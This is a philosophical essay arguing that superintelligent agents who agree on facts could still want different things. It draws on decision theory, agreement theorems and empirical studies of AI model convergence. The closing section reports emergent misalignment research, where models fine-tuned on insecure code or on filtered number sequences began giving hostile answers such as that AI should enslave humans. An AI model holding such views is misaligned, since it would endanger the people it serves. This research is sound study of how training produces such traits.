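# Why shared beliefs would not give superintelligent agents shared goals

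## What the claim says: shared beliefs, shared goals and shared choices

A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at prediction, planning and finding means to its ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the idea in roughly this sense in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The definition covers only skill at getting results, so a superintelligence may or may not be wise or kind. People sometimes predict what such agents would do from this skill alone. They argue that a mind that capable will see that some course of action is unwise, so no such mind will take it.

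One claim of this form is that every advanced mind will understand that building a still smarter mind is dangerous, so every one will stop. If true, this would matter a great deal, because much of the worry about advanced AI starts from the thought that a capable system could improve itself or build a more capable successor, and that the result could then do the same. AI systems are usually expected to do this because greater capability helps with any goal. Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, disputes that reasoning in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), but makes a much weaker claim than that every advanced mind will stop. On a podcast from Lawfare, which published the paper, Salib said that if the ability to see the risk of self-improvement emerges first, the danger of runaway self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

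### The missing premise

The strong claim starts from the premise that every superintelligence will believe that building a smarter successor is dangerous, and concludes that every superintelligence will refrain from building one. This doesn't follow from the premise alone, because a mind could understand the danger and build anyway. The conclusion would follow if we added a premise about wants, most obviously that every superintelligence would rather avoid this danger than have whatever the successor might bring.

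People often agree on the facts and still want different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson quotes one of his examples. A mother does not want her son John to play football, because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

The word "dangerous" combines an estimate with a judgement, which makes it easy to miss the gap between beliefs and goals. "There is a one-in-five chance that the successor will switch off its maker" is an estimate, and a maker that doesn't mind being switched off can fully accept it. Calling this a danger adds the judgement that the outcome is bad for someone or something in particular.

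An empirical belief is a belief about how the world is or what an action would cause, as opposed to what is worth wanting. Motivation is whatever makes an agent prefer one outcome to another and act on that preference. Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, made nearly the same distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. For example, two friends may argue over where to have dinner because one dislikes the other's favourite restaurant, even though they agree on all the facts about it.

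A belief about what somebody wants is still a belief. In Stevenson's example, two people disagree about whether most voters will favour a proposed tax. They disagree about the voters' attitudes, but their own attitudes to the tax may be identical. Similarly, a superintelligence might know in complete detail what human beings want without necessarily wanting any of those things itself.

David Hume thought that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. Other philosophers hold that a moral belief brings some motive with it. The definition of empirical belief leaves that dispute open, since it excludes beliefs about what is worth wanting from the "facts" on which all advanced minds might agree.

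A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a final goal. Bostrom uses survival as an example of something an agent can value in either way. Humans often seem to value their own survival for its own sake. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi might not, but it would still have an instrumental reason to keep running, because it can't calculate more decimals after it stops.

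So the missing premise could be true in either of two ways. All superintelligences might share a final goal that a successor would threaten, or their final goals might differ widely while a successor threatened nearly all of them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, bears on the first possibility. His instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would have some instrumental reasons in common, bears on the second.

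### Where evidence enters a decision

Decision theorists have a standard formula that shows where beliefs and wants each do their work. The expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*. P is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs the act, and on the common reading it measures how confident the agent is. U, the utility, measures how strongly the agent prefers the outcome. The theory's advice is to choose the act with the highest total. Nothing in it requires selfishness: an agent can assign a high utility to a stranger's welfare, or a higher one to a child's life than to its own.

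The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. The entry works through the example twice, with different utilities, which we can treat as those of two walkers who have read the same forecast.

| | Wet | Dry, carrying umbrella | Dry, hands free | EU of taking it | EU of leaving it |
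|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Second walker | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

The two walkers agree on every probability and rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they differ in how much they mind carrying an umbrella. For the first walker, carrying one lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, and for the second it lies only a third of the way up. The first should therefore take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half, and the second only when it is above two thirds. If the forecast is 0.6, the first walker should take the umbrella and the second should leave it at home.

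If the forecast rose to 0.9, both would take umbrellas, but neither would have changed their mind about how bad it is to get wet. Evidence by itself bears on P, not on U. This can be hard to see because new information often seems to change what people want. Stevenson mentions the child who no longer wants to touch a live coal after learning that it burns. In terms of the formula, the child disliked burns all along, and the lesson raised the probability the child assigns to a burn given a touch.

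*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on competitors to expected utility theory, calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists aversion to risk among the challenges to it. If a rational agent may give risk a weight of its own, then agents with the same beliefs could also choose differently because they weigh risk differently.

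### Agreement on facts, on outcomes and on acts

"They will all agree" can mean that the agents agree on the facts, on which outcomes are better, or on which act to perform. Two medical researchers may agree about what each of two treatments would cure but disagree about which disease matters more. Researchers who want the same cure may disagree about whether a treatment works, and so about whether to fund it. People can also favour the same act for opposite reasons, so agreement on the act does not guarantee agreement on the facts or on which outcomes are better.

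People can also make the same choice when they share neither beliefs nor goals. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a rich and fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people support the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The rest support it because they expect a little traffic that will make life slightly more convenient and leave the old ways alone, which is what they want. Mongin calls this agreement in preference, but not in the reasons for it, spurious unanimity.

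Two acts and one uncertain event are enough to construct a case in which agents with different beliefs and opposite preferences make the same choice. Suppose act *a* brings outcome *c* if the event happens and outcome *d* if it does not, while act *b* does the reverse. An agent who thinks the event more likely than not, and who prefers *c*, will choose *a*. So will an agent who thinks the event less likely than not and prefers *d*. Mongin shows that, under the standard axioms, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people hold different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

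If the second agent adopts the first agent's view of the event, it still prefers *d*, so it switches to *b* and the two no longer agree. The same would happen at the river if a trustworthy study convinced everybody that the flood was coming. Agents can therefore lose a consensus on what to do as they learn more and their beliefs converge. An observer who saw two AI systems both holding off from building successors could not conclude that they shared a goal, or that they would keep holding off after sharing what they knew.

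Many disputes do end once the facts are known. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to aim at the same good outcomes, points out that much apparent moral disagreement is really empirical. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. To claim that all advanced minds will stop building smarter ones is to treat every difference between them as empirical.

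The claim conflates belief convergence with convergence of motivation. Belief convergence means that agents with different origins come to hold the same empirical beliefs, while convergence of motivation means that they come to prefer the same outcomes or the same course of action.

### Goals that refer to their holder

Even "the same goal" is ambiguous. An agent-relative goal refers to the agent who holds it, as "that I survive" does. Two agents who both have this goal are rivals if there is only enough power to run one of them. An agent-neutral goal, such as "that somebody work out more decimals of pi", doesn't refer to the agent who holds it. Two agents with this goal want the same outcome, and the goal gives neither a reason to mind if the other does the calculating.

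The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* reviews several ways of distinguishing agent-relative from agent-neutral reasons, which do not quite match. In Philip Pettit's version, a reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, drew the distinction in terms of aims. Ethical egoism gives different people different aims, since it tells each person to promote their own welfare, while utilitarianism counts welfare the same no matter whose it is and so gives everyone a common aim.

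Many human wants are agent-relative. Forethought gives the example of hunger, where each person cares far more about avoiding their own starvation than about sparing other people from it. A statement such as "every advanced mind will want to avoid being replaced" could easily describe an agent-relative want too. Each mind would then have a reason to prevent its own replacement, but it might not object to anyone else's.

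### Five tests

A claim that all advanced minds will refrain from something has to get from what they believe to what they do, and then from each of them to all of them. It can break down at any of five points, which are easiest to check in this order:

1. Do the agents share the relevant beliefs? In the example, each must expect much the same things of a successor.
2. Do those beliefs, or moral knowledge, bring a shared motive?
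3. Failing that, does a practical reason to refrain arise from nearly any goal an agent might have?
4. Does that reason still hold when others may act differently? An agent that would gladly stop if everyone stopped may think again if it expects a rival to carry on.
5. How many exceptions would make the claim false? The answer depends on what the claim is for, and on how much a single agent that goes ahead can do alone.

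## Would superintelligent agents share their beliefs?

For a claim about all advanced minds to hold, agents only have to agree on the questions that bear on the choice they face. If the choice is whether to build a successor, these include how likely the successor is to keep its maker's goals and how likely a rival is to build one first. Anyone making such a claim must show that agents with different histories would arrive at much the same probabilities on these questions before they have to choose.

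Skill at prediction doesn't guarantee shared beliefs. If one excellent forecaster gives a war a 20% chance and another gives it 40%, neither outcome will prove either of them wrong. The case for agreement therefore needs a different argument, and the best-known one is a theorem about people who know each other's estimates.

### Agents who start from the same prior

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence, and its posterior is the set it assigns after taking some evidence into account. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The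 result holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and never show it to each other.

This works because another person's estimate is evidence. In one of Aumann's illustrations, two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

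Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4. Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that the true state is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. The true state is 1, so Alice has two possible states left and estimates 1/2, while Bob has three left and estimates 1/3.

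Each can work out the other's estimate in advance. Alice knows that Bob has three states left, and Bob knows that Alice would say 1/2 whichever pair she had learned. But Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his estimate. As far as he knows, the state could be 3, in which case Alice would have learned {3, 4} and couldn't tell whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

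Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that conversation closes the gap. If two agents share a prior and each has finitely many possible pieces of information, they will reach the same estimate just by announcing their figures in turn and revising them. In the example:

1. Alice says 1/2. Bob learns nothing, since she would have said that in any case.
2. Bob says 1/3. This rules out state 4, where he would have said 1.
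3. Alice says 1/2 again, because she already knew that the state wasn't 4. If she had learned {3, 4}, however, Bob's answer would have left her with state 3 alone and she would now have said 0. So Bob can rule out state 3.
4. Bob has only states 1 and 2 left, and says 1/2.

Anyone listening to the first three announcements would have thought the two agents were stuck in disagreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, for any number of steps, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting figures until the last step.

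The probability they agree on may also be less accurate than the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose Alice sees one toss of a fair coin, Bob sees another, and they want the probability that the two tosses match. Each says 1/2, and neither has a reason to change their estimate, though they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare.

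Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) found that lack of time is mostly not an obstacle to agreement between real agents, though he had expected it to be. Two agents with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. This bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know. For a 95% chance of coming within 0.1, about 2,000 messages are enough, up to a constant factor.

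Computation is harder. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate this conversation. However, its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and 1/ε⁶ is already a million when ε is 0.1. He expected that others could improve it considerably.

Agreement does not guarantee that the shared estimate is accurate. Aaronson points out that two agents who ignored all their evidence and assigned a probability of 1/2 to everything would agree before they communicated. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question the conditions under which the agreed estimate is roughly correct.

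Trust is a more serious problem for superintelligent agents. Announcements create common knowledge only if the listener believes them, and an agent whose goals conflict with its listener's may gain by lying. Suppose Bob will build a successor only if he thinks it is safe, and Alice doesn't want him to build one. Alice then has a reason to overstate the danger. So shared beliefs may depend partly on shared goals, which is a problem for an argument that shared beliefs lead to shared goals.

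Agreement theorems can also cover objectives, though only in a limited sense. Aaronson's result applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a plan's score on some objective. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which cites Aaronson, is an agreement-based analysis of alignment, the match between an AI's goals and the goals its makers intended. But agreeing on a score is still agreeing on an estimate. Two agents could agree exactly on how much a plan would improve human health even if only one of them cares about human health.

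### Agents who start from different priors

The economist John Harsanyi held that two agents should have the same prior, because people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other still disagree strongly, but thought this inconclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

Robin Hanson, another economist, has pressed the case for a single prior furthest. In Aaronson's account, Hanson starts by supposing that you and I have different priors. Whatever caused the difference might have gone the other way, and then I would hold your opinions and you would hold mine. Hanson therefore asks each of us to reason from a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over the priors we might have ended up with. From there it is hard to see why I should favour my own prior.

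This argument may be stronger for machines than for people. A superintelligence could perhaps trace one of its starting assumptions to an engineer's arbitrary choice, and might then discount it. But it would need some pre-prior to do this, and two agents could have different pre-priors as well. Aaronson replies that Alice can calculate what she would expect under Bob's prior without adopting that expectation herself.

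No one has found a prior that every rational agent would have to adopt. One candidate assigns higher probability to experiences that shorter computer programs could generate. Aaronson objects that when several events are about equally complex, their relative probabilities depend mostly on the choice of programming language, which is arbitrary.

Different priors matter less when there is plenty of evidence. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two agents who watch the same stream of data. In the version in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, the agents' probabilities for the whole future of the stream converge if neither agent gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, calls such agents "not too opinionated".

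Suppose Alice and Bob both think a coin is either fair or biased to land heads two-thirds of the time. Alice gives a probability of 0.1 that it is biased, and Bob gives 0.9. If 40 of the first 60 tosses are heads, Bayes's rule raises Alice's probability to 0.77 and Bob's to above 0.99. If 80 of the first 120 are heads, Alice's reaches 0.99 as well. But somebody who started at exactly zero would stay there however many heads came up.

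The theorem covers only what the agents will both observe, which limits how far it applies to choices like building a successor. Agents that never build one never observe what it would have done. They can run smaller tests and agree on the results, but their priors may still lead them to disagree about how far those results carry over to a much more capable system. They also have to decide at a particular time, and the theorem doesn't give a date by which their opinions will have merged.

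### What AI models have in common so far

Existing neural networks offer a partial check on this, because different groups train them separately. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, these representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are better at finding the ones that work for many.

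Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

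Later tests have mostly narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks look more alike on some measures even when they have nothing in common. They estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions. Correcting for it reduced the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

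Even the shared neighbours may reflect only broad categories. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in both models because there is nothing closer. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many cars, the nearest might be one in the same pose for the vision model and one of the same make for the language model. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection can't fully explain the drop.

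The dispute continues. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the items into a single tree by the shortest possible links. They found that more capable models increasingly agree on which items are linked, though much less on how long the links are, and took this as evidence of convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links the models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result. They also attributed part of the decline found by Gröger and colleagues to the method of correction, and concluded that global convergence "remains open". By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models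 are converging to.

Agents with the same representations can still hold different beliefs, just as two people who sort horses into the same breeds can disagree about which horse will win a race. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring belief by comparing how 71 language models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

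These results are some evidence that as AI models improve, they come to give the same answers, but also a reason not to treat that agreement as a sign of truth. The models learned from overlapping data, mostly human-written text, so the results are weak evidence about minds that began on different planets.

### Questions that evidence may never settle

Evidence changes an agent's mind only when it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. In terms of odds, Bayes's rule is

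posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if H is true ÷ probability of the evidence if H is false)

When the ratio in brackets is 1, the agent's belief does not change. An example is the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. If the simulation is good enough, everything we observe is as likely inside it as outside, so two agents with different priors can disagree about the hypothesis forever. Their disagreement matters because some people offer the possibility of a simulation as a reason for restraint.

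Agents may also disagree about what follows from their own existence. Suppose a fair coin toss decided whether there would be one observer (heads) or a thousand (tails), and all you know besides this is that you exist. Some philosophers say you should still give tails a probability of 1/2. Others say you should favour the outcome with more observers in proportion to their number, which gives tails a probability of 1000/1001. The two sides agree about the coin and about what you have seen, so more observations of the ordinary kind won't settle the disagreement. Aaronson lists differing assumptions of this sort among plausible reasons why people disagree.

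The same difficulty affects predictions about distant agents. A civilisation too far away for any signal to reach us might be expanding, might have chosen not to expand or might not exist. An agent can reason about it from physics, biology and the choices of nearby minds. But it can't check the answer, and its estimate will depend on its prior and on what it infers from its own existence.

### How much agreement to grant

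It seems reasonable to assume that superintelligent agents would agree closely wherever evidence is plentiful and available to all of them. This would include most of physics and engineering, the results of any test they could all repeat, and the behaviour of systems they could all inspect. They wouldn't need to trust one another, since each could check the evidence itself. I would not assume agreement where the answer depends mainly on a prior, or where one agent has to take a rival's word for something.

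A claim passes this first test if available evidence would settle the underlying belief before the agents have to choose. "A successor might not keep its maker's goals" probably passes. "The chance of that is above 10% for every design anyone could build" is much less likely to pass. A claim that depends on all advanced minds agreeing about whether they live in a simulation fails unless somebody can show why their priors would match.

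## Do the same beliefs lead to the same choice?

Suppose a claim about all advanced minds passes the first test, so that the agents agree on every fact relevant to their choice. They could still choose differently, as the two walkers with the same forecast did, and their values could differ much more than the walkers' did.

### Two agents and one launch

Alice and Bob are superintelligent agents, and each is deciding whether to send a probe to another star. Both think the launch has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and a 0.1 chance of creating a dangerous rival instead, perhaps because the probe stops following instructions. Each gives staying home a utility of 0 and the rival a utility of −50. But Alice badly wants to reach other stars and values success at 100, while Bob cares mainly about home and values success at 1. Their expected utilities from launching are:

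Alice: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 85

Bob: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1

So Alice launches and Bob does not. Neither has made a mistake or knows anything that could change the other's mind. They also rank the outcomes in the same order, with success best and the rival worst, so both could sincerely call the launch dangerous.

Each agent's utilities have their own scale, so the two −50s don't mean that Alice and Bob dread the rival equally. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 would leave his choices unchanged. Each agent's choice depends on how the possible loss compares with the possible gain. Alice's loss would be half the size of her gain, while Bob's would be fifty times the size of his.

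An agent that values success at S and the rival at −L should launch whenever the chance of a rival is below

S ÷ (S + L)

This threshold is 2/3 for Alice and 1/51, or about 2%, for Bob. If they agree that the risk is below 2%, both would launch, and if they agree that it is above 67%, both would stay home. At any shared estimate in between, Alice would launch and Bob would stay home.

A prediction that every advanced mind would stay home is therefore correct only if even the agent most eager to go would stay. An agent that valued success at 10,000 would accept a risk of up to 99.5%, and one that wanted the rival to exist would launch whatever the risk.

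### Could intelligence rule out some goals?

The example assigns Alice her values. Someone could object that such an intelligent agent would see that they are reckless and give them up. But if Hume was right that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire, this belief alone can't make her give them up. The belief that a bridge is about to collapse makes a driver turn back and a news photographer hurry towards it, because they want different things. Hume thought that even beliefs about what would be good to do don't move people without a desire.

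The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. According to the thesis, an agent could exist at nearly every point on the graph. The exceptions are minor. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

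Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own. First, an agent's other desires may outweigh that motivation. Alice might feel some reluctance because she believes launching is reckless, and launch anyway. Second, an agent could become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Third, engineers might build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, so a theory about how beliefs move people wouldn't apply to it.

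An opponent has to rule out all three. They must show that some belief would give anyone who held it a motive to stay home, that every superintelligence would hold that belief, and that the motive would outweigh any others.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at getting results, so a highly intelligent agent could have an irrational goal. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at acting on it, for example by getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

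The prediction is about what powerful agents will do, and their power comes from skill at getting results, so it doesn't depend on how we define intelligence. A critic could define intelligence to include having sensible goals, but Alice could still launch the probe even if that definition excluded her.

The thesis is about which agents are possible. It counts against the idea that intelligence alone would stop Alice from launching, but it leaves open whether anyone will ever build an agent like her. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy.

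### Armstrong's construction argument

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower thesis, because he thinks the original is false if we take it literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. Others are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong sets these aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. The argument goes roughly as follows:

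1. Choose any goal towards which someone could measure progress, and turn it into a reward signal.
2. Imagine an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises this reward. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, would do this for any reward signal, though nobody could ever build it.
3. Give the imaginary agent the job of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the goal as effectively as possible.
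4. The designer is impossible, but the machine it designs is not. If the designer would succeed, a highly intelligent agent with that goal can exist.

Armstrong then argues that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to accept that, for some goal, no process of evolution or reinforcement learning could ever produce an efficient agent that pursues it. A human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. A well-resourced society that tried to achieve the goal itself would also have to fail, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

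A critic could reply that the imaginary designer already combines great intelligence with the goal in question, which is the combination in dispute. The human builders avoid this problem because they don't need to share the goal. Armstrong suggests that a being might threaten to destroy humanity unless the builders produce the design. The critic then has to explain what would stop them, or at what point the machine would drop the goal as it became more capable.

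For agents that humans could really build, Armstrong defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on their goals. He does not claim to have proved the thesis for them. He argues partly that human goals already vary enormously, and that a digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals. Alice's goal, to reach as many stars as possible, seems an easy case by comparison because it is simple to measure and doesn't mention intelligence.

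### Agreement that ends when beliefs converge

The launch can also produce what Mongin called spurious unanimity, where agents with different values agree on what to do only because their beliefs differ too. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same values as before but haven't yet compared their evidence. Alice puts the chance of a rival at 0.8 and Bob at 0.1. Then they share what they know and settle on 0.4.

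| | Alice's chance of a rival | Alice's EU of launching | Bob's chance of a rival | Bob's EU of launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.8 | −20 | 0.1 | −4.1 |
| After sharing | 0.4 | 40 | 0.4 | −19.4 |

Before they talk, both stay home. Alice is eager to go but thinks the launch will probably end badly, while Bob expects it to go well but hardly cares. After they talk, Alice launches, but Bob is more worried than before and still stays home.

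We can check for this kind of agreement by asking what each agent would do with the other's probabilities. Alice would launch if she shared Bob's estimate of 0.1, so their agreement depended on a difference in belief. If Bob's estimate had been 0.7, she would have stayed home with his estimate, her own, or any in between.

### Can choices separate beliefs from values?

All of these examples treat probabilities and utilities as separate quantities, but decision theorists have long known that an agent's choices may not be enough to determine each one separately. The expected utility formula multiplies each probability by a utility, and only the product affects the choice. Utility can be state-dependent, meaning that the value of a thing depends on the state of the world, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. We can then raise the probability of a state, lower all the utilities in that state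 to match, and predict the same choices.

For Bob, the rival contributes 0.1 × (−50) = −5 to the value of launching, and success contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A third agent, Carol, could put the probability of a rival at 0.5 but value it at −10 and success at 1.8. Her products would also be −5 and 0.9, so she would not launch either.

A bet would not necessarily distinguish Bob from Carol. Suppose a launch is already under way, and someone offers each of them a ticket that pays £1 if it creates a rival. Bob thinks the chance is 0.1, so he will pay up to 10p. Carol thinks the chance is 0.5, so she would pay up to 50p if money were worth the same to her with or without a rival. But money may be worth less to her in a world with a dangerous rival, where there is less to spend it on. If a pound is worth 0.2 to her in that world and 1.8 in a world without a rival, she will also pay up to 10p.

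Someone who believes in convergence could use this to deny that Alice and Bob have different values. Bob would also refuse to launch if he had Alice's utilities of 100 and −50 but put the chance of a rival at 0.92. On this description, they disagree only about the facts, so more evidence should lead them to agree.

But changing the description doesn't make Bob easier to persuade. With his original values, he puts the odds of a rival at 1 to 9 and will launch once they fall below 1 to 50. With Alice's values, he puts the odds at about 11 to 1 and will launch once they fall below 2 to 1. Either way, new evidence has to favour safety by a factor of about 5.6 before he changes his mind, whereas Alice needed no new evidence.

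Evidence other than choices can also show what an agent believes. Alice and Bob may have watched the same thousand test launches, a hundred of which went wrong, or somebody may be able to inspect how each of them calculates the risk. If all this evidence points to a risk of 0.1, it would be strange to insist that Bob believes it is 0.92. If an agent's beliefs were only a summary of its choices, "all advanced minds will share their beliefs" would have no definite meaning, and the argument for convergence would lose its premise.

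The objection does limit what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour. This complicates experiments on what AI models prefer, since a model may favour an outcome because of what it expects that outcome to lead to.

### Do AI models come to prefer the same things?

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models which outcome they preferred in many different pairs, and fitted a utility to each outcome from the answers. The largest models were fairly consistent. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

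The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities were. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that this was because the models had learned from much of the same text, not because minds come to want the same things as they learn more.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses that each expressed one of ten values, such as security or achievement. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, picked the best response from sets of four. How often the models favoured each value correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

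Some of that contrast is probably noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions while most of the models answered 75,000. The average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99, so the models seem to have converged on the priorities of the people whose writing they learned from. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about their values correlated with their choices at only about 0.3.

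The models in these two experiments only had to pick an answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When the models chose between two questions to answer, the median correlation between their preferences was 0.79. For tasks from different occupations, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement. Given tools and free time, the models chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read news about astronomy.

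Models also agree on questions that have no single correct answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to choose one answer from many equally valid ones. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". No fact about the world makes "oak" the right answer, so the models can't have reached it by understanding the world better. The most conformist models were heavily post-trained assistants from the major companies. Post-training is the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text.

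Copying human readers doesn't fully explain the agreement either. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages that models and people picked out in 120 web documents. Agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for models from 2026, which is 4.4 times the level between two human readers. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but stopped at about the level between two readers. So the newer models share some habits in choosing passages that human readers don't.

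### Changing what a model does without teaching it much

A model's conduct can apparently change a lot without much change in what it knows, which suggests that knowledge alone does not determine conduct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

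In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code, but had the user ask for the flaws, for instance to use in teaching. That model did not become hostile. Both models were trained on the same code, so the difference can't come from what they learned from it about programming. Betley and colleagues think it came from the apparent intent behind the answers.

The training examples held only code, so they gave the model little reason to change its beliefs about people or politics. Its knowledge may still have changed, because the trained models also differed markedly from the controls on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and a false answer can come from a changed belief or from a willingness to deceive. Hostile answers were more common in more capable models, with a rate close to zero in weaker models and about 50% in the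 newer GPT-4.1.

A follow-up, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, used training data with even less content. Researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same training on flawed code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, though it is hard to see what facts about the world the second model could have learned from them.

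Such changes are uneven, and a model's earlier training affects where they appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards.

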